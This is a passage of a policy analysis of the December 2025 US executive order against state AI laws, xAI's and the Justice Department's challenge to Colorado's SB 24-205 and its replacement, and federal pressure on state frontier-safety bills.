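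The FCC's legal power is doubtful in either case. The Communications Act gives it authority over telecommunications and, to a lesser extent, information services. Bullock argues that, under current precedent, AI systems are neither. He also cites Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who concluded that the FCC was highly unlikely to succeed. The agency might instead propose a standard to Congress, which would remove the problem of authority but require a new statute.

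Section 5 puts financial pressure on states regardless of the kind of law they have. A state with an "onerous" law on the Commerce list loses its "non-deployment" money from BEAD, the federal broadband program, as far as federal law allows. States had planned to spend this money on something other than building networks, and Bullock put the national total at more than $21 billion. The Markup's *Trump orders crackdown on state AI regulation* (2025) reported that $1.8 billion in broadband funding was potentially at stake in California. The order itself may threaten less, because much of that money was already committed to specific projects.

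One listed law is enough to make a state ineligible. California could lose the money because of SB 53, its rules on automated decisions or its training-data law, and repealing one would not help if another stayed on the list. States would have grounds to sue. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island struck down similar conditions that the Transportation Department had attached to its grants to make states cooperate on immigration. Bullock still thought the funding section was the part of the draft most likely to influence state legislation, because even a delay of several years could deter states that depend on the money.

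### The "truthful outputs" argument

Sections 4 and 7 of the order refer to state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". This language targets algorithmic discrimination laws. Hendrix pointed out that it also resembles Trump's earlier order on "woke AI" in the federal government. Section 7 requires the FTC to explain when its governing statute, which bans deceptive business practices, preempts such state laws.

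The order does not define a truthful output or set out the argument in full. The reasoning appears to be:

1. A model trained on accurate data gives a true result, such as a forecast of how well an applicant will do in a job.
2. If the results are worse for one protected group, a law against disparate impact makes the company change them.
3. The changed results are false, and a company that presents them as true deceives its customers.
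4. Federal law forbids deception, so the company cannot obey both laws and the state law must give way.

The last step is an ordinary claim of conflict preemption. The second and third are much weaker, as a hiring model shows.

Suppose a retailer buys a model that estimates each applicant's chance of staying in a job for a year, and interviews everyone who scores at least 60 percent. Of 100 men and 100 women who apply, 50 men and 30 women reach the cutoff. The model gives lower scores to applicants with gaps in their work history, and more of the women have gaps because they took time off to raise children. The retailer's records show that people with gaps stay just as long as everyone else, so the model has been underestimating them. If a discrimination law leads the vendor to remove that factor, more women reach the cutoff and the model's output becomes more truthful, because its estimates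 are more accurate.

The order's argument is strongest if the estimates are accurate for both groups and women leave more often because the late shifts clash with childcare. The vendor could bring the interview rates closer together by adding ten points to every woman's score, but a woman with a 50 percent chance of staying would then appear to have a 60 percent chance. If the vendor still sold the score as an honest forecast, the retailer could fairly call it deceptive.

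But SB 24-205 did not require the retailer to adjust the scores. It concerned only *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, and under established employment law an employer can often justify a neutral criterion that is necessary for the job, unless a less discriminatory one would work equally well. Since 1991, federal law has also forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex. The retailer could leave the system's output alone and change how it used the scores, for example by offering fixed shifts, interviewing more people or giving more weight to a work sample.

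A better argument for the order is that developers do not control how employers use their models, so they may decide that the safest response to an open-ended duty of care is to adjust scores in advance. The order similarly warns that Colorado's law "may even force" false results. But section 7 covers only state laws that *require* alterations, and a company that adjusts its scores out of caution has not shown that it was unable to obey both state and federal law.

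Sacks described Colorado's law more broadly, saying in Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'* that a model's disparate impact on a protected group would be illegal. His description leaves out both the word "unlawful" in the definition and the act's defenses for companies that take reasonable care.

Sacks gave his best-known example in a post on December 8, when he blamed "ideological meddling" for "black George Washington", according to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group. He was referring to Google's Gemini model, which had generated images of historical figures with the wrong ethnicity. The images were plainly inaccurate, so the idea of a truthful output applies more easily to them than to a hiring score. But Google suspended the feature in February 2024, three months before Colorado enacted SB 24-205, and the law would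 not have treated an image generator as high-risk unless someone used it for a consequential decision.

Bullock notes that a policy statement like the FTC's generally cannot preempt state law on its own, though companies could cite it in court. He also considers the preemption argument new. Under President Biden, the FTC had suggested nearly the reverse, warning that selling or using racially biased algorithms could be an unfair or deceptive practice.

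The argument has little bearing on frontier safety laws. SB 53 lets developers choose their safeguards. A safeguard that stops a model from giving accurate instructions for a nerve agent does literally alter a truthful output, but the state does not require that alteration.

### The exemptions in section 8(b)

Section 8 asks Sacks and the president's science and technology assistant, Michael Kratsios, to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. Under section 8(b), they may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on four subjects:

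- child safety;
- computing and data center infrastructure, except for general permitting reforms;
- the state government's own purchase and use of AI;
- "other topics as shall be determined".

Child safety had drawn the broadest opposition to the 2025 moratorium. DLA Piper connected the data center exemption to communities' interest in controlling construction near them. Neither frontier safety nor algorithmic discrimination is on the list, but the third exemption could preserve a limited version of either kind of law. A state could refuse to buy a hiring tool that had not passed a bias test, or a frontier model whose developer had no safety framework, but the exemption would not let it impose those conditions on private buyers. The last exemption, for additional topics, could cover frontier safety, but the order does not say who will choose those topics or how.

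These exemptions apply only to the recommendation to Congress. As Casey Mock, a lecturer at Duke University, stressed in NEPC's *Tomorrow's Mess*, the task force could still sue over a child safety law, and the Commerce Department could still deny a state funding because of one. Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025), in *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, told clients of the law firm Fenwick that laws on children and on state use of AI "will not be invalidated", but the order does not guarantee this.

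Accounts differ on whether the exemptions were new. Broadband Breakfast's *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order* states that the draft already protected state laws on child safety, infrastructure and procurement, and that the White House later added the permitting exception and the "other topics" clause. The draft that Transformer released has no such list, and its section 8 is a single paragraph calling for a preemption bill. DLA Piper and Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, also treat the exemptions as additions, and Public Citizen's section-by-section summary of the draft mentions none. Broadband Breakfast may have seen a later version, but its account is wrong about the November 19 draft.

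In the three weeks before the signing, the White House removed its criticism of SB 53 from the draft order and promised that any bill it proposed would spare some state laws. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) cites the exemptions and the FTC's limited task as evidence of a narrower aim, and calls it unlikely that the administration will target state privacy and biometrics laws. That is a reasonable reading of the administration's priorities, but the order's text does not prevent the agencies from going further.

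### What officials said about the targets

Sacks's statements help explain the order because each of its six operative sections gives him a role, either advising the agencies or helping to write the proposed bill. In the weeks around the signing, he spoke much more about bias rules than about catastrophic risk. His December 8 post objected that California, Colorado and Illinois were trying to penalize "algorithmic discrimination", so California was still a target, but for its approach to bias rather than for SB 53.

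Trump had made a similar argument in November, at an investment forum on the day the draft circulated. He warned that with separate state rules "you'll have one woke state and you'll have to do all woke", according to TechYes' *Trump executive order ai state laws*.

At the signing, Trump mainly complained that companies would need approval from many states. Hendrix reported that Trump named California, New York and Illinois but no particular law. His complaint does not fit either kind of state law well, since California's SB 53 requires no official to approve a model and Colorado's SB 24-205 did not require companies to get a license before using AI. States Newsroom's *Trump signs order intended to block states from regulating AI* (2025) reported that Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, spoke only of a "single national framework".

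Sacks was more selective at the ceremony, saying that the administration would resist only "the most onerous and excessive state regulations" and promising to leave child safety laws alone. That promise goes further than the order's text, since section 8(b) does not bind the task force. He also complained of more than 1,000 state bills, a quarter of them in California, New York and Illinois. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, 136 of the AI bills introduced in 2025 became law, and only a handful of those would impose broad duties on developers or deployers.

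The day after the signing, Sacks was unsure about targeting California, according to Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). The Governor of California's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) included the state's laws on frontier models and catastrophic harms, such as SB 53, among those the order threatened.

### Why California's law dropped out

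The published accounts of the signing contain no official explanation for the deletion. The change and several circumstances around it are documented, but every explanation of the motive is an inference.

The simplest explanation is that the White House toned down the whole opening section. It cut the draft's references to "DEI", regulatory capture and 1,000 bills along with the passage on SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's comparison, which the draft's text confirms. Editors who wanted a less combative text might have cut the attack on California without deciding anything about frontier safety laws. But this does not explain why they kept the Colorado example.

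Colorado's law was easier to criticize than California's SB 53, partly because Colorado's own Democratic leaders had doubts about it. Governor Jared Polis had supported broad federal preemption, according to Bullock, and Attorney General Phil Weiser had asked the legislature to revise the law. Weiser still promised to fight the order in court, as KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025) reported. Unlike SB 53, Colorado's law was also a fitting target for the administration's campaign against "woke" AI. Sacks's December 8 post focused on algorithmic discrimination, which suggests that the White House had settled on this message by the week of the signing.

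Industry support for SB 53 may be another reason the order did not name California. MultiState reported that the major developers had largely supported the law or stayed neutral. AI companies led by OpenAI and Google, along with Andreessen Horowitz, had lobbied for months before the order, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Presenting SB 53 as a threat to the industry would have been awkward when much of the industry accepted it. But there is no record of a company asking the White House to remove the passage, and a company could support SB 53 and still want a federal law to replace it.

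On the day Trump signed the order, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed changes to the RAISE Act that would make it nearly identical to California's SB 53. DLA Piper noted the coincidence and suggested that the range of acceptable state regulation might be narrowing toward the California model. The timing could suggest a political understanding between the states and the White House, but no such agreement is documented. Hochul may have been responding to pressure from Washington or from companies in New York, and at the signing Trump still named New York as a state whose approval companies should not need.

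MultiState suspected that the November draft was mainly a threat, meant to push Congress into adding preemption to the defense bill. If so, the White House may have listed more targets than it intended to pursue, and had less reason to keep them once that effort failed. This explanation fits the reported pause in work on the order while Congress debated, but it does not explain why the final order kept the funding threat and the lawsuits almost unchanged, even though they were the parts of the draft that put the most pressure on states.

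The campaign against "woke" AI best explains why Colorado remained as the order's example, since Sacks and Trump both made that case publicly before the signing. The evidence that the White House had decided to spare SB 53 is much weaker. Sacks was still unsure about California a day after the signing, and the FCC still had instructions to consider a standard that could preempt SB 53.

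## The lawsuit against Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the only state law that the December 2025 order named, and it became the first state AI law that the Justice Department challenged in court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the department joined the suit on April 24. No judge has ruled on their arguments. The court paused enforcement because Colorado agreed to it, and in May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one. Most of the changes had appeared in a draft that Governor Jared Polis's working group produced before xAI sued.

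### From the complaint to the pause

xAI develops the chatbot Grok. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) asked the federal district court in Colorado to declare SB 24-205 unconstitutional and to stop Attorney General Phil Weiser from enforcing it against the company. The law was due to take effect on June 30, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The complaint has six counts: two on free speech, two on interstate commerce, one on vagueness and one on equal protection.

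The equal protection count allowed the Justice Department to join the case. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the United States may join a suit over denial of equal protection on grounds such as race or sex if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The department filed that certificate on April 24, Colorado did not object, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico allowed the department to join the same day. The statute required him to do so, so his order was not a judgment on the strength of the claims.

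The department would not have this automatic right in a suit against a frontier safety law, because those laws do not classify people by race or sex. It could ask a court's permission to join such a suit, or bring its own. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, argues in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) that the department relied on a private plaintiff in Colorado and would face greater challenges if it sued alone.

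The free-speech claims appear to be xAI's alone, though accounts differ. The Justice Department announced only an equal protection claim, and Rocky Mountain Voice, a regional news site, reported that the department did not take up xAI's other counts. But Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) attributes free-speech arguments to both xAI and the department, and the law firm McDermott also describes a compelled-speech claim.

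Also on April 24, the parties asked the court to suspend the case and pause enforcement. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. The docket, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces, gives the terms:

- Colorado may not start enforcement, or even an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.
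- xAI must file that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules, and may have to amend its complaint.
- All other deadlines are suspended, including Colorado's June 12 deadline to answer the complaint.

The order rests on the parties' agreement. Jung overstates what happened by counting it as the AI Litigation Task Force's first win and writing that the court "fully blocked enforcement". To grant a preliminary injunction over Colorado's objection, a judge would have had to consider whether xAI was likely to win, which Chung did not discuss. He reasoned that a pause would not harm xAI, would save the parties money and the court time, and would serve the public interest.

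Colorado gave up little under the existing law by agreeing to the pause, because that law was not yet in force and legislators were negotiating its replacement. But the order also covers any replacement they passed in the same session, and its text does not limit the pause to xAI. If Colorado adopted final rules on December 15, 2026, for example, xAI would have until January 12 to seek an injunction. If the court then ruled on March 31, the attorney general could never pursue violations from before mid-April, even though the new law's duties begin on January 1.

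### Free speech

xAI's first free-speech claim concerns Grok's output. xAI argues that a duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination would force it to alter Grok's answers, and that users have a right to receive the unaltered ones. It adds that the law singles out certain content, since it covers outputs about jobs and loans but not outputs about computer code. It also accuses Colorado of favoring a viewpoint, because the law exempts some efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. If a court agreed, it would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that it chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest.

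Colorado never had to answer the lawsuit, but it would probably have argued that the law regulated decisions rather than speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without counting as a law that regulates speech. A score that leads an employer to reject someone is likewise part of a hiring decision. This argument is stronger against employers and vendors of hiring tools than against the developer of a general chatbot, because that developer doesn't make the decisions and may not know about them.

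The claim about output would be hard to use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which leave the content of a model's answers to the developer.

xAI's second free-speech claim is a much greater threat to frontier safety laws. It attacks the duties to give deployers documentation about bias, publish a summary of how the company manages the risk of discrimination, and report discrimination to the attorney general. xAI argues that all of these compel speech and deserve strict scrutiny, and cites *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the decision that blocked parts of California's reporting law for social media companies.

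The outcome may depend on *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court applied a much easier test to a rule requiring lawyers to disclose facts about fees in their advertisements. States use that precedent to defend disclosure laws. xAI argues in its complaint that the precedent doesn't apply because it covers only misleading advertising, because documentation about bias does not propose a sale, and because the disclosures are neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. To support the last point, xAI cites several pending lawsuits over biased algorithms and research that lists dozens of ways to measure fairness. The company argues that it would have to adopt Colorado's view of what discrimination is in order to describe how it reduces discrimination.

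Colorado could reply, as California could for SB 53, that a company describing its own tests reports facts about its product. Courts have also disagreed about how far *Zauderer* extends. The federal appeals court that covers New York has applied it to disclosures that had nothing to do with deceptive advertising, and has upheld rules on calorie counts and on labels for products containing mercury. The RAISE Act might therefore get a friendlier hearing than SB 53, which would come before courts bound by *X Corp.*

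A challenger could reuse much of this argument against a safety framework requirement, because frameworks involve predictions and rely on the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. But a frontier safety law has no equivalent of Colorado's diversity exemption, so it would be harder to argue that the state favors a viewpoint. Incident reports are easier to defend than frameworks because they mostly describe events and go to a government office, as many workplace accident reports do.

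xAI also argues that Colorado had no need to compel disclosure. AI laboratories and academics already publish studies of bias, including one by Anthropic on its Claude 2 model, and the state could test models itself. Neither point works as well against SB 53. California's legislature found gaps in voluntary safety reporting, and a state cannot test an unreleased model, or inspect the security around it, without the developer's cooperation.

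xAI has already sued over a law that only requires disclosure. In late 2025 it challenged California's training-data law, as Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, describes. That law has nothing to do with discrimination, so xAI's objections to state AI rules go beyond the complaint about "woke" AI that dominates its case against Colorado.

### Equal protection

The equal protection claim, which xAI and the Justice Department share, is the closest to the White House's criticism of Colorado. The first of its two parts concerns the diversity exemption. xAI argues that a company could balance its results by race in the name of diversity and escape liability, while a company that did not adjust its model would risk penalties for any disparate impact. xAI relies on *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North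 Carolina.

The second part concerns the duty itself. In its complaint, quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the department argues that employers and lenders would adjust their systems to remove differences between groups, until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". On this view, a law against unequal results would lead companies to treat people differently by race.

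Colorado had a reasonable defense of the exemption, which covered efforts to *expand* a pool, such as advertising a job more widely, and did not require anyone to make them. Other civil rights laws would still have applied when the employer chose among the applicants. If a court had found that the exemption favored some races over others, it could have struck down the exemption and left the rest of the law in force.

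If SB 24-205's duty, which reached only "unlawful" disparate impact, is unconstitutional because it makes companies pay attention to race, parts of federal employment and housing law are open to the same objection. Federal law has restricted disparate impact for decades. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, though it warned against remedies that amount to quotas.

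xAI is inconsistent on this point. When it argues that Colorado had less restrictive options, it describes existing civil rights statutes as bans on intentional discrimination. When it argues that SB 24-205 adds little, it states that the same federal statutes "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes". The second description is closer to the law on employment and housing, and it undermines the suggestion that Colorado had invented a radical new duty.

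No part of this claim applies to a frontier safety law, because a duty to publish a framework or report an incident gives a developer no reason to treat anyone differently by race or sex.

### Interstate commerce and vagueness

Only xAI appears to have raised the two commerce claims. The first is that Colorado regulated business in other states. SB 24-205 protected any Colorado resident, and its text did not require the resident to be in Colorado when the decision was made. xAI gives the example of a Colorado resident who visits a health care company's office in another state. If that office used Grok for a medical decision, xAI could be liable in Colorado, even though it built Grok in California and has no Colorado office.

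The example shows a real drafting problem, but xAI's own complaint weakens its case. The Supreme Court's *Ross* decision on pork left room to strike down laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. xAI alleges that it has many registered users and business customers in Colorado. The attorney general could also have resolved the medical example by adopting a rule that limited the law to decisions with a closer link to Colorado.

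This argument applies better to New York's RAISE Act than to California's SB 53. To show that Colorado was regulating beyond its borders, the complaint points out that xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California. By the same reasoning, New York is regulating out-of-state companies when it applies the RAISE Act to them, whereas California is regulating companies based there.

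The second commerce claim uses the *Pike* test, which weighs a law's burden on interstate trade against its local benefit. xAI argues that it might have to retrain Grok for the whole country, and that Colorado offered no legislative findings that AI was causing discrimination. To support its claim, xAI quotes the December 2025 order on the burden of 50 different sets of rules. Colorado could have answered that much of the burden on xAI was speculative, because the law required reasonable care, not retraining.

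A frontier developer would have a weaker *Pike* claim, because paperwork costs far less than retraining a model. SB 53 also contains the kind of legislative findings that xAI faults Colorado for omitting.

xAI also argues that the law is vague. It asks how a company could know what counts as "historical discrimination", and whether the term includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century. It also objects to "reasonable care", "substantial factor" and "credible report", and to the attorney general's power to interpret all these terms. Colorado could respond that courts have applied "reasonable care" in negligence cases for centuries, and cite the law's presumption in favor of companies that carried out its listed duties. "Historical discrimination" was harder to defend because the law did not define it.

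The frontier statutes are less exposed to a vagueness challenge because they set their main thresholds in numbers. A developer could still argue that it is unclear when a model "materially" contributes to a catastrophe, or when an incident shows a materially higher risk. The original RAISE Act would have been easier to challenge because it banned deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk", but New York removed that ban in the March 2026 amendments (Cooley, 2026).

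### What Colorado put in its place

Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, 2026, a week after the Justice Department joined the suit. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. Its duties take effect on January 1, 2027.

The new law covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about a person's access to a job, loan, home or similar opportunity. Unlike the earlier law, it does not cover legal services. It does not mention algorithmic discrimination, according to CFO Dive, a business news site.

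| Duty | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk management program and impact assessments | Deployers | Dropped |
| Technical documentation | Developers, including how they tested for discrimination | Developers, covering intended uses, training data, limitations and human review |
| Notice that a system is in use | Before the decision | When the consumer interacts with the system |
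| Explanation of an unfavorable decision | Principal reasons, the system's contribution and its data | Plain-language description of the system's role within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Kept in both laws | Kept in both laws |
| Human review | On appeal, where technically feasible | "Meaningful" review and reconsideration on request |
| Chance to fix a violation | A defense for companies that found and cured it themselves | 60 days' warning before the state sues, where a cure is possible, until 2030 |

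Suppose an employer uses a hiring model that rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. SB 24-205 would have required the employer to look for that risk in its impact assessment and annual review. SB 26-189 instead requires it to tell a rejected applicant that the model played a role, correct any wrong data and let her ask for human review. The employer does not have to check for the disparity, which one applicant is unlikely to discover from her own rejection.

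She could still sue under existing civil rights law, and SB 26-189 helps in one respect by setting out how courts divide fault between the developer and the employer. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of the technology, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A software vendor therefore can't use its contract to pass the whole cost of its own discrimination to a customer.

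### Why Colorado retreated

Colorado's leaders had doubts about SB 24-205 well before the federal campaign began. When Polis signed it in May 2024, he objected that it regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent", which is close to the Justice Department's later complaint. The following month, Polis, Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it. xAI recounts this history at length because it can use the defendant's own words against the law.

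On May 5, 2025, Polis, Weiser and several other Colorado Democrats asked the legislature to delay the law until January 2027. A US House committee approved the moratorium on state AI laws nine days later. In August, Polis called a special session and Weiser described the law as "really problematic", but legislators could agree only to delay it from February to June 30, 2026.

The most useful evidence on federal influence is a draft that the governor's working group released in March 2026, before xAI sued. According to Cooley, the draft removed the law's duty to avoid discrimination, risk programs, impact assessments, annual reviews and incident reports to the attorney general. It also moved the law's start date to January 1, 2027. The group included legislators, industry representatives and consumers, and the governor's office said that industry and consumer advocates broadly supported the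 proposal, according to Bloomberg Government.

xAI and the Justice Department therefore cannot have caused the main cuts. In one respect the bill became stricter after they went to court: the March draft gave companies 90 days to fix a violation, and the enacted law gives them 60. The pause in enforcement also took some pressure off the legislature, because companies no longer faced penalties from June 30 if it failed to act.

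The December 2025 order is harder to rule out as an influence. It came three months before the draft and threatened states like Colorado with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. Legislators left the law's duties intact through two sessions in 2025, then replaced them by large majorities in 2026. Federal pressure may have helped persuade the law's supporters to settle. But the approaching start date also gave them a reason to settle, and Representative Brianna Titone, a co-sponsor of the 2024 law, told Bloomberg that leaving a complex AI bill until the end of a session was "par for the course".

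On balance, opposition inside Colorado accounts for most of the retreat from the old law. State leaders and technology companies had sought a narrower law for nearly two years, and the March draft contained what they wanted. Federal pressure probably made the old law harder to defend, but the available evidence does not show that this pressure determined the contents of the new one.

### Where the case stands

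The suit is still open but inactive. By November 16, 2026, Colorado had not answered the complaint and xAI had neither amended it nor asked for an injunction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. xAI may still pursue the case, since its 28-day period begins only when Colorado adopts final rules. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) took comments on draft rules until October 26.

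Businesses and consumer groups are now arguing over those rules. The US Chamber of Commerce wants companies to have at least 12 months after the rules are final before they must comply. Weiser's office has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that the promise does not bind the office. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organizations asked for stronger rules.

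If xAI continues, it will have to rewrite its case, because its complaint attacks a law that Colorado has repealed. The equal protection claim and the claim about Grok's output mainly challenged the old law's duty to prevent discrimination, which the new law does not contain. Without an equal protection claim, the Justice Department would also lose its basis for entering the case. xAI could still object to the documentation that developers must give deployers. A revived suit would then be largely about compelled disclosure, and a ruling on that could matter more to California and New York than anything in the original dispute over bias.

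Federal agencies kept using Colorado as an example after the repeal. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a new federal proposal specifically mentioned the repealed law. The Federal Trade Commission also proposed the policy statement that the December 2025 order had requested. The statement warns that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

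The Task Force has been less active in court. Jung's account of its record in June 2026 included only the Colorado case. Illinois's discrimination law, HB 3773, would be an obvious next target because it is already in force.

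## Federal pressure on frontier safety laws after the order

Frontier safety laws remained a target after the White House removed SB 53 from the December 2025 order. Two members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to put New York's RAISE Act on its list of "onerous" state laws, and White House officials pressed Republican legislators in three states over similar bills. This pressure worked on bills in Republican states. No federal agency is known to have taken formal action against an enacted frontier safety law.

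### The letter to the Commerce Department

On February 19, 2026, Republican Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, copying Attorney General Pam Bondi. They asked Commerce to list Colorado's SB 24-205, the RAISE Act and New York City's Local Law 144 (Evans, 2026).

They called Colorado's duties on algorithmic discrimination vague, duplicative and technically infeasible, and pointed out that Governor Polis himself wanted a federal law to replace them. They also cited a Colorado think tank's estimate that the law could cost 40,000 jobs by 2030. They objected that Local Law 144 makes employers check hiring tools for disparate impact on overlapping groups, such as Black women, which they considered out of step with established discrimination law. The order asked for a list of state laws, so a city ordinance did not clearly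 fit.

Evans and Langworthy objected that the RAISE Act imposes "mandatory annual audits, incident reporting, and broad liability provisions". They also argued that it makes New York a "de facto national regulator" because it applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state.

Of the three burdens they named, only incident reporting accurately describes the act as amended. A large developer has to explain how it uses outside evaluators, but it does not have to hire an auditor every year. The act limits liability to capped penalties that only the attorney general can seek. Local Law 144 is the law in the letter that requires an outside audit.

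The error is partly excusable because Governor Hochul did not sign the amendments until March 27, so the tougher original text was still law in February. But Hochul had proposed the changes in December. The letter also bases its claims about audits and liability on a May 2025 press release about New York's budget, issued a month before the legislature passed the RAISE Act.

The complaint about national reach does not depend on these details, and it applies equally to SB 53. Evans and Langworthy left SB 53 off their list, but this does not show that they accepted it. They wrote as members from states with new AI laws, neither represents California, and they said their list was not comprehensive. S&P Global treated the RAISE Act as an addition to the expected federal targets, which had been Colorado's law and an Illinois biometric privacy law.

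### Utah's HB 286

A week before the letter, the White House had intervened against a frontier safety bill in Utah, a Republican state. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored the bill, HB 286, titled *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026). It used California's computing and revenue thresholds and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, summarize their risk assessments before each release and report incidents within 15 days, as in California. The penalties matched those in New York's amended law. The bill also protected employees who reported safety concerns.

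Fiefia added a second plan, on child protection, for large developers whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors. These developers would have had to publish how they assessed risks such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm. They would also have had 15 days to tell the state about any chatbot behavior that would count as recklessly injuring a child if a person did it.

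A Utah House committee approved HB 286 unanimously, according to Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*. On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), stating that the administration was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo gives no reasons and cites no law. White House officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times over two weeks without proposing any changes, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026).

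UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that the House majority leader then had the bill set aside and that it never received a final vote. The bill died when the session closed on March 6. Fiefia plans to work on a revised version, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

Federal opposition is the most likely reason Utah's bill failed, although the memo had no legal force and the state's House leaders made the decision themselves. The bill had passed its committee without a dissenting vote, and House Speaker Mike Schultz said afterward that he understood the administration's concerns about states legislating on national security.

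The episode is hard to reconcile with the administration's promises on child safety. When the December order was signed, David Sacks said the administration would leave child safety laws alone, and the order directed officials not to propose preempting them. On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states cited the order's exemptions in a letter asking Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

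Because the memo gave no reasons, it is unclear from the Utah case alone whether the White House objected to the child protection plan or to the rules on catastrophic risk. Two later cases suggest it objected to the rules on catastrophic risk. Republican bills in Nebraska and Tennessee originally resembled the California and New York laws, according to Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026). White House officials spoke to legislators in both states, and both bills were narrowed to cover only chatbots. Ken Yager, the Tennessee sponsor, told a committee on April 7 that the White House had suggested the amendment and had phoned that morning. He said the bill "does not regulate an entity simply because they are a frontier developer".

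A source familiar with the talks told Axios that the bills had come up in broader conversations about the president's priorities. That is compatible with Yager's account, the best available evidence that the administration objected to frontier rules themselves. The administration had less influence over states run by Democrats. New York enacted its amended law during the same period, and Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

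### What the agencies have done

The December order gave three agencies tasks that could affect frontier safety laws, and most of the work is late:

| Task | Due | Last confirmed status |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished on June 22 |
| Commerce notice tying broadband money to the list | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished on June 22 |
| FCC proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list on June 22 |
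| FTC statement on "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | Proposed in July; comments closed July 31 |

Commerce missed its March 11 deadline for publishing the list. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that Commerce had neither completed nor announced it, and Andy Jung confirmed in his June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation that it was still missing. The list had probably still not appeared by December, but the last firm evidence is from June. Some websites nevertheless describe the list as if it existed. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* (2026) gives March 11 as its publication date and includes SB 53 among the laws on it. The wiki's editors may have mistaken the deadline for the publication date.

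Nobody outside the government knows whether Commerce would include a frontier safety law on its list. The order's category of disclosure rules that "would violate the First Amendment" could cover several kinds of law. Soon after the signing, Morrison Foerster (2025) asked whether companion chatbot statutes in California and New York would appear on the list.

Commerce's delay in publishing its list of state laws has protected frontier safety laws more than it protected Colorado's. According to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, Commerce is meant to identify laws under the order before referring them to the Justice Department, but the department joined the Colorado suit without waiting for a referral. The part of the order that best fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act is a federal reporting standard for AI developers, and the FCC's deadline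 to open a proceeding on that standard starts only when Commerce publishes the list. The FCC could open a proceeding on its own initiative, but it would still face serious doubts about its authority over AI.

The broadband money is also stuck, for reasons that may have little to do with AI. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the BEAD program, was holding back about $20 billion in June. Its head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September, NTIA announced that some of the money would go to homes and businesses that lacked service and had been left out of the previous year's bidding. It then said more guidance was not coming right away, Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*.

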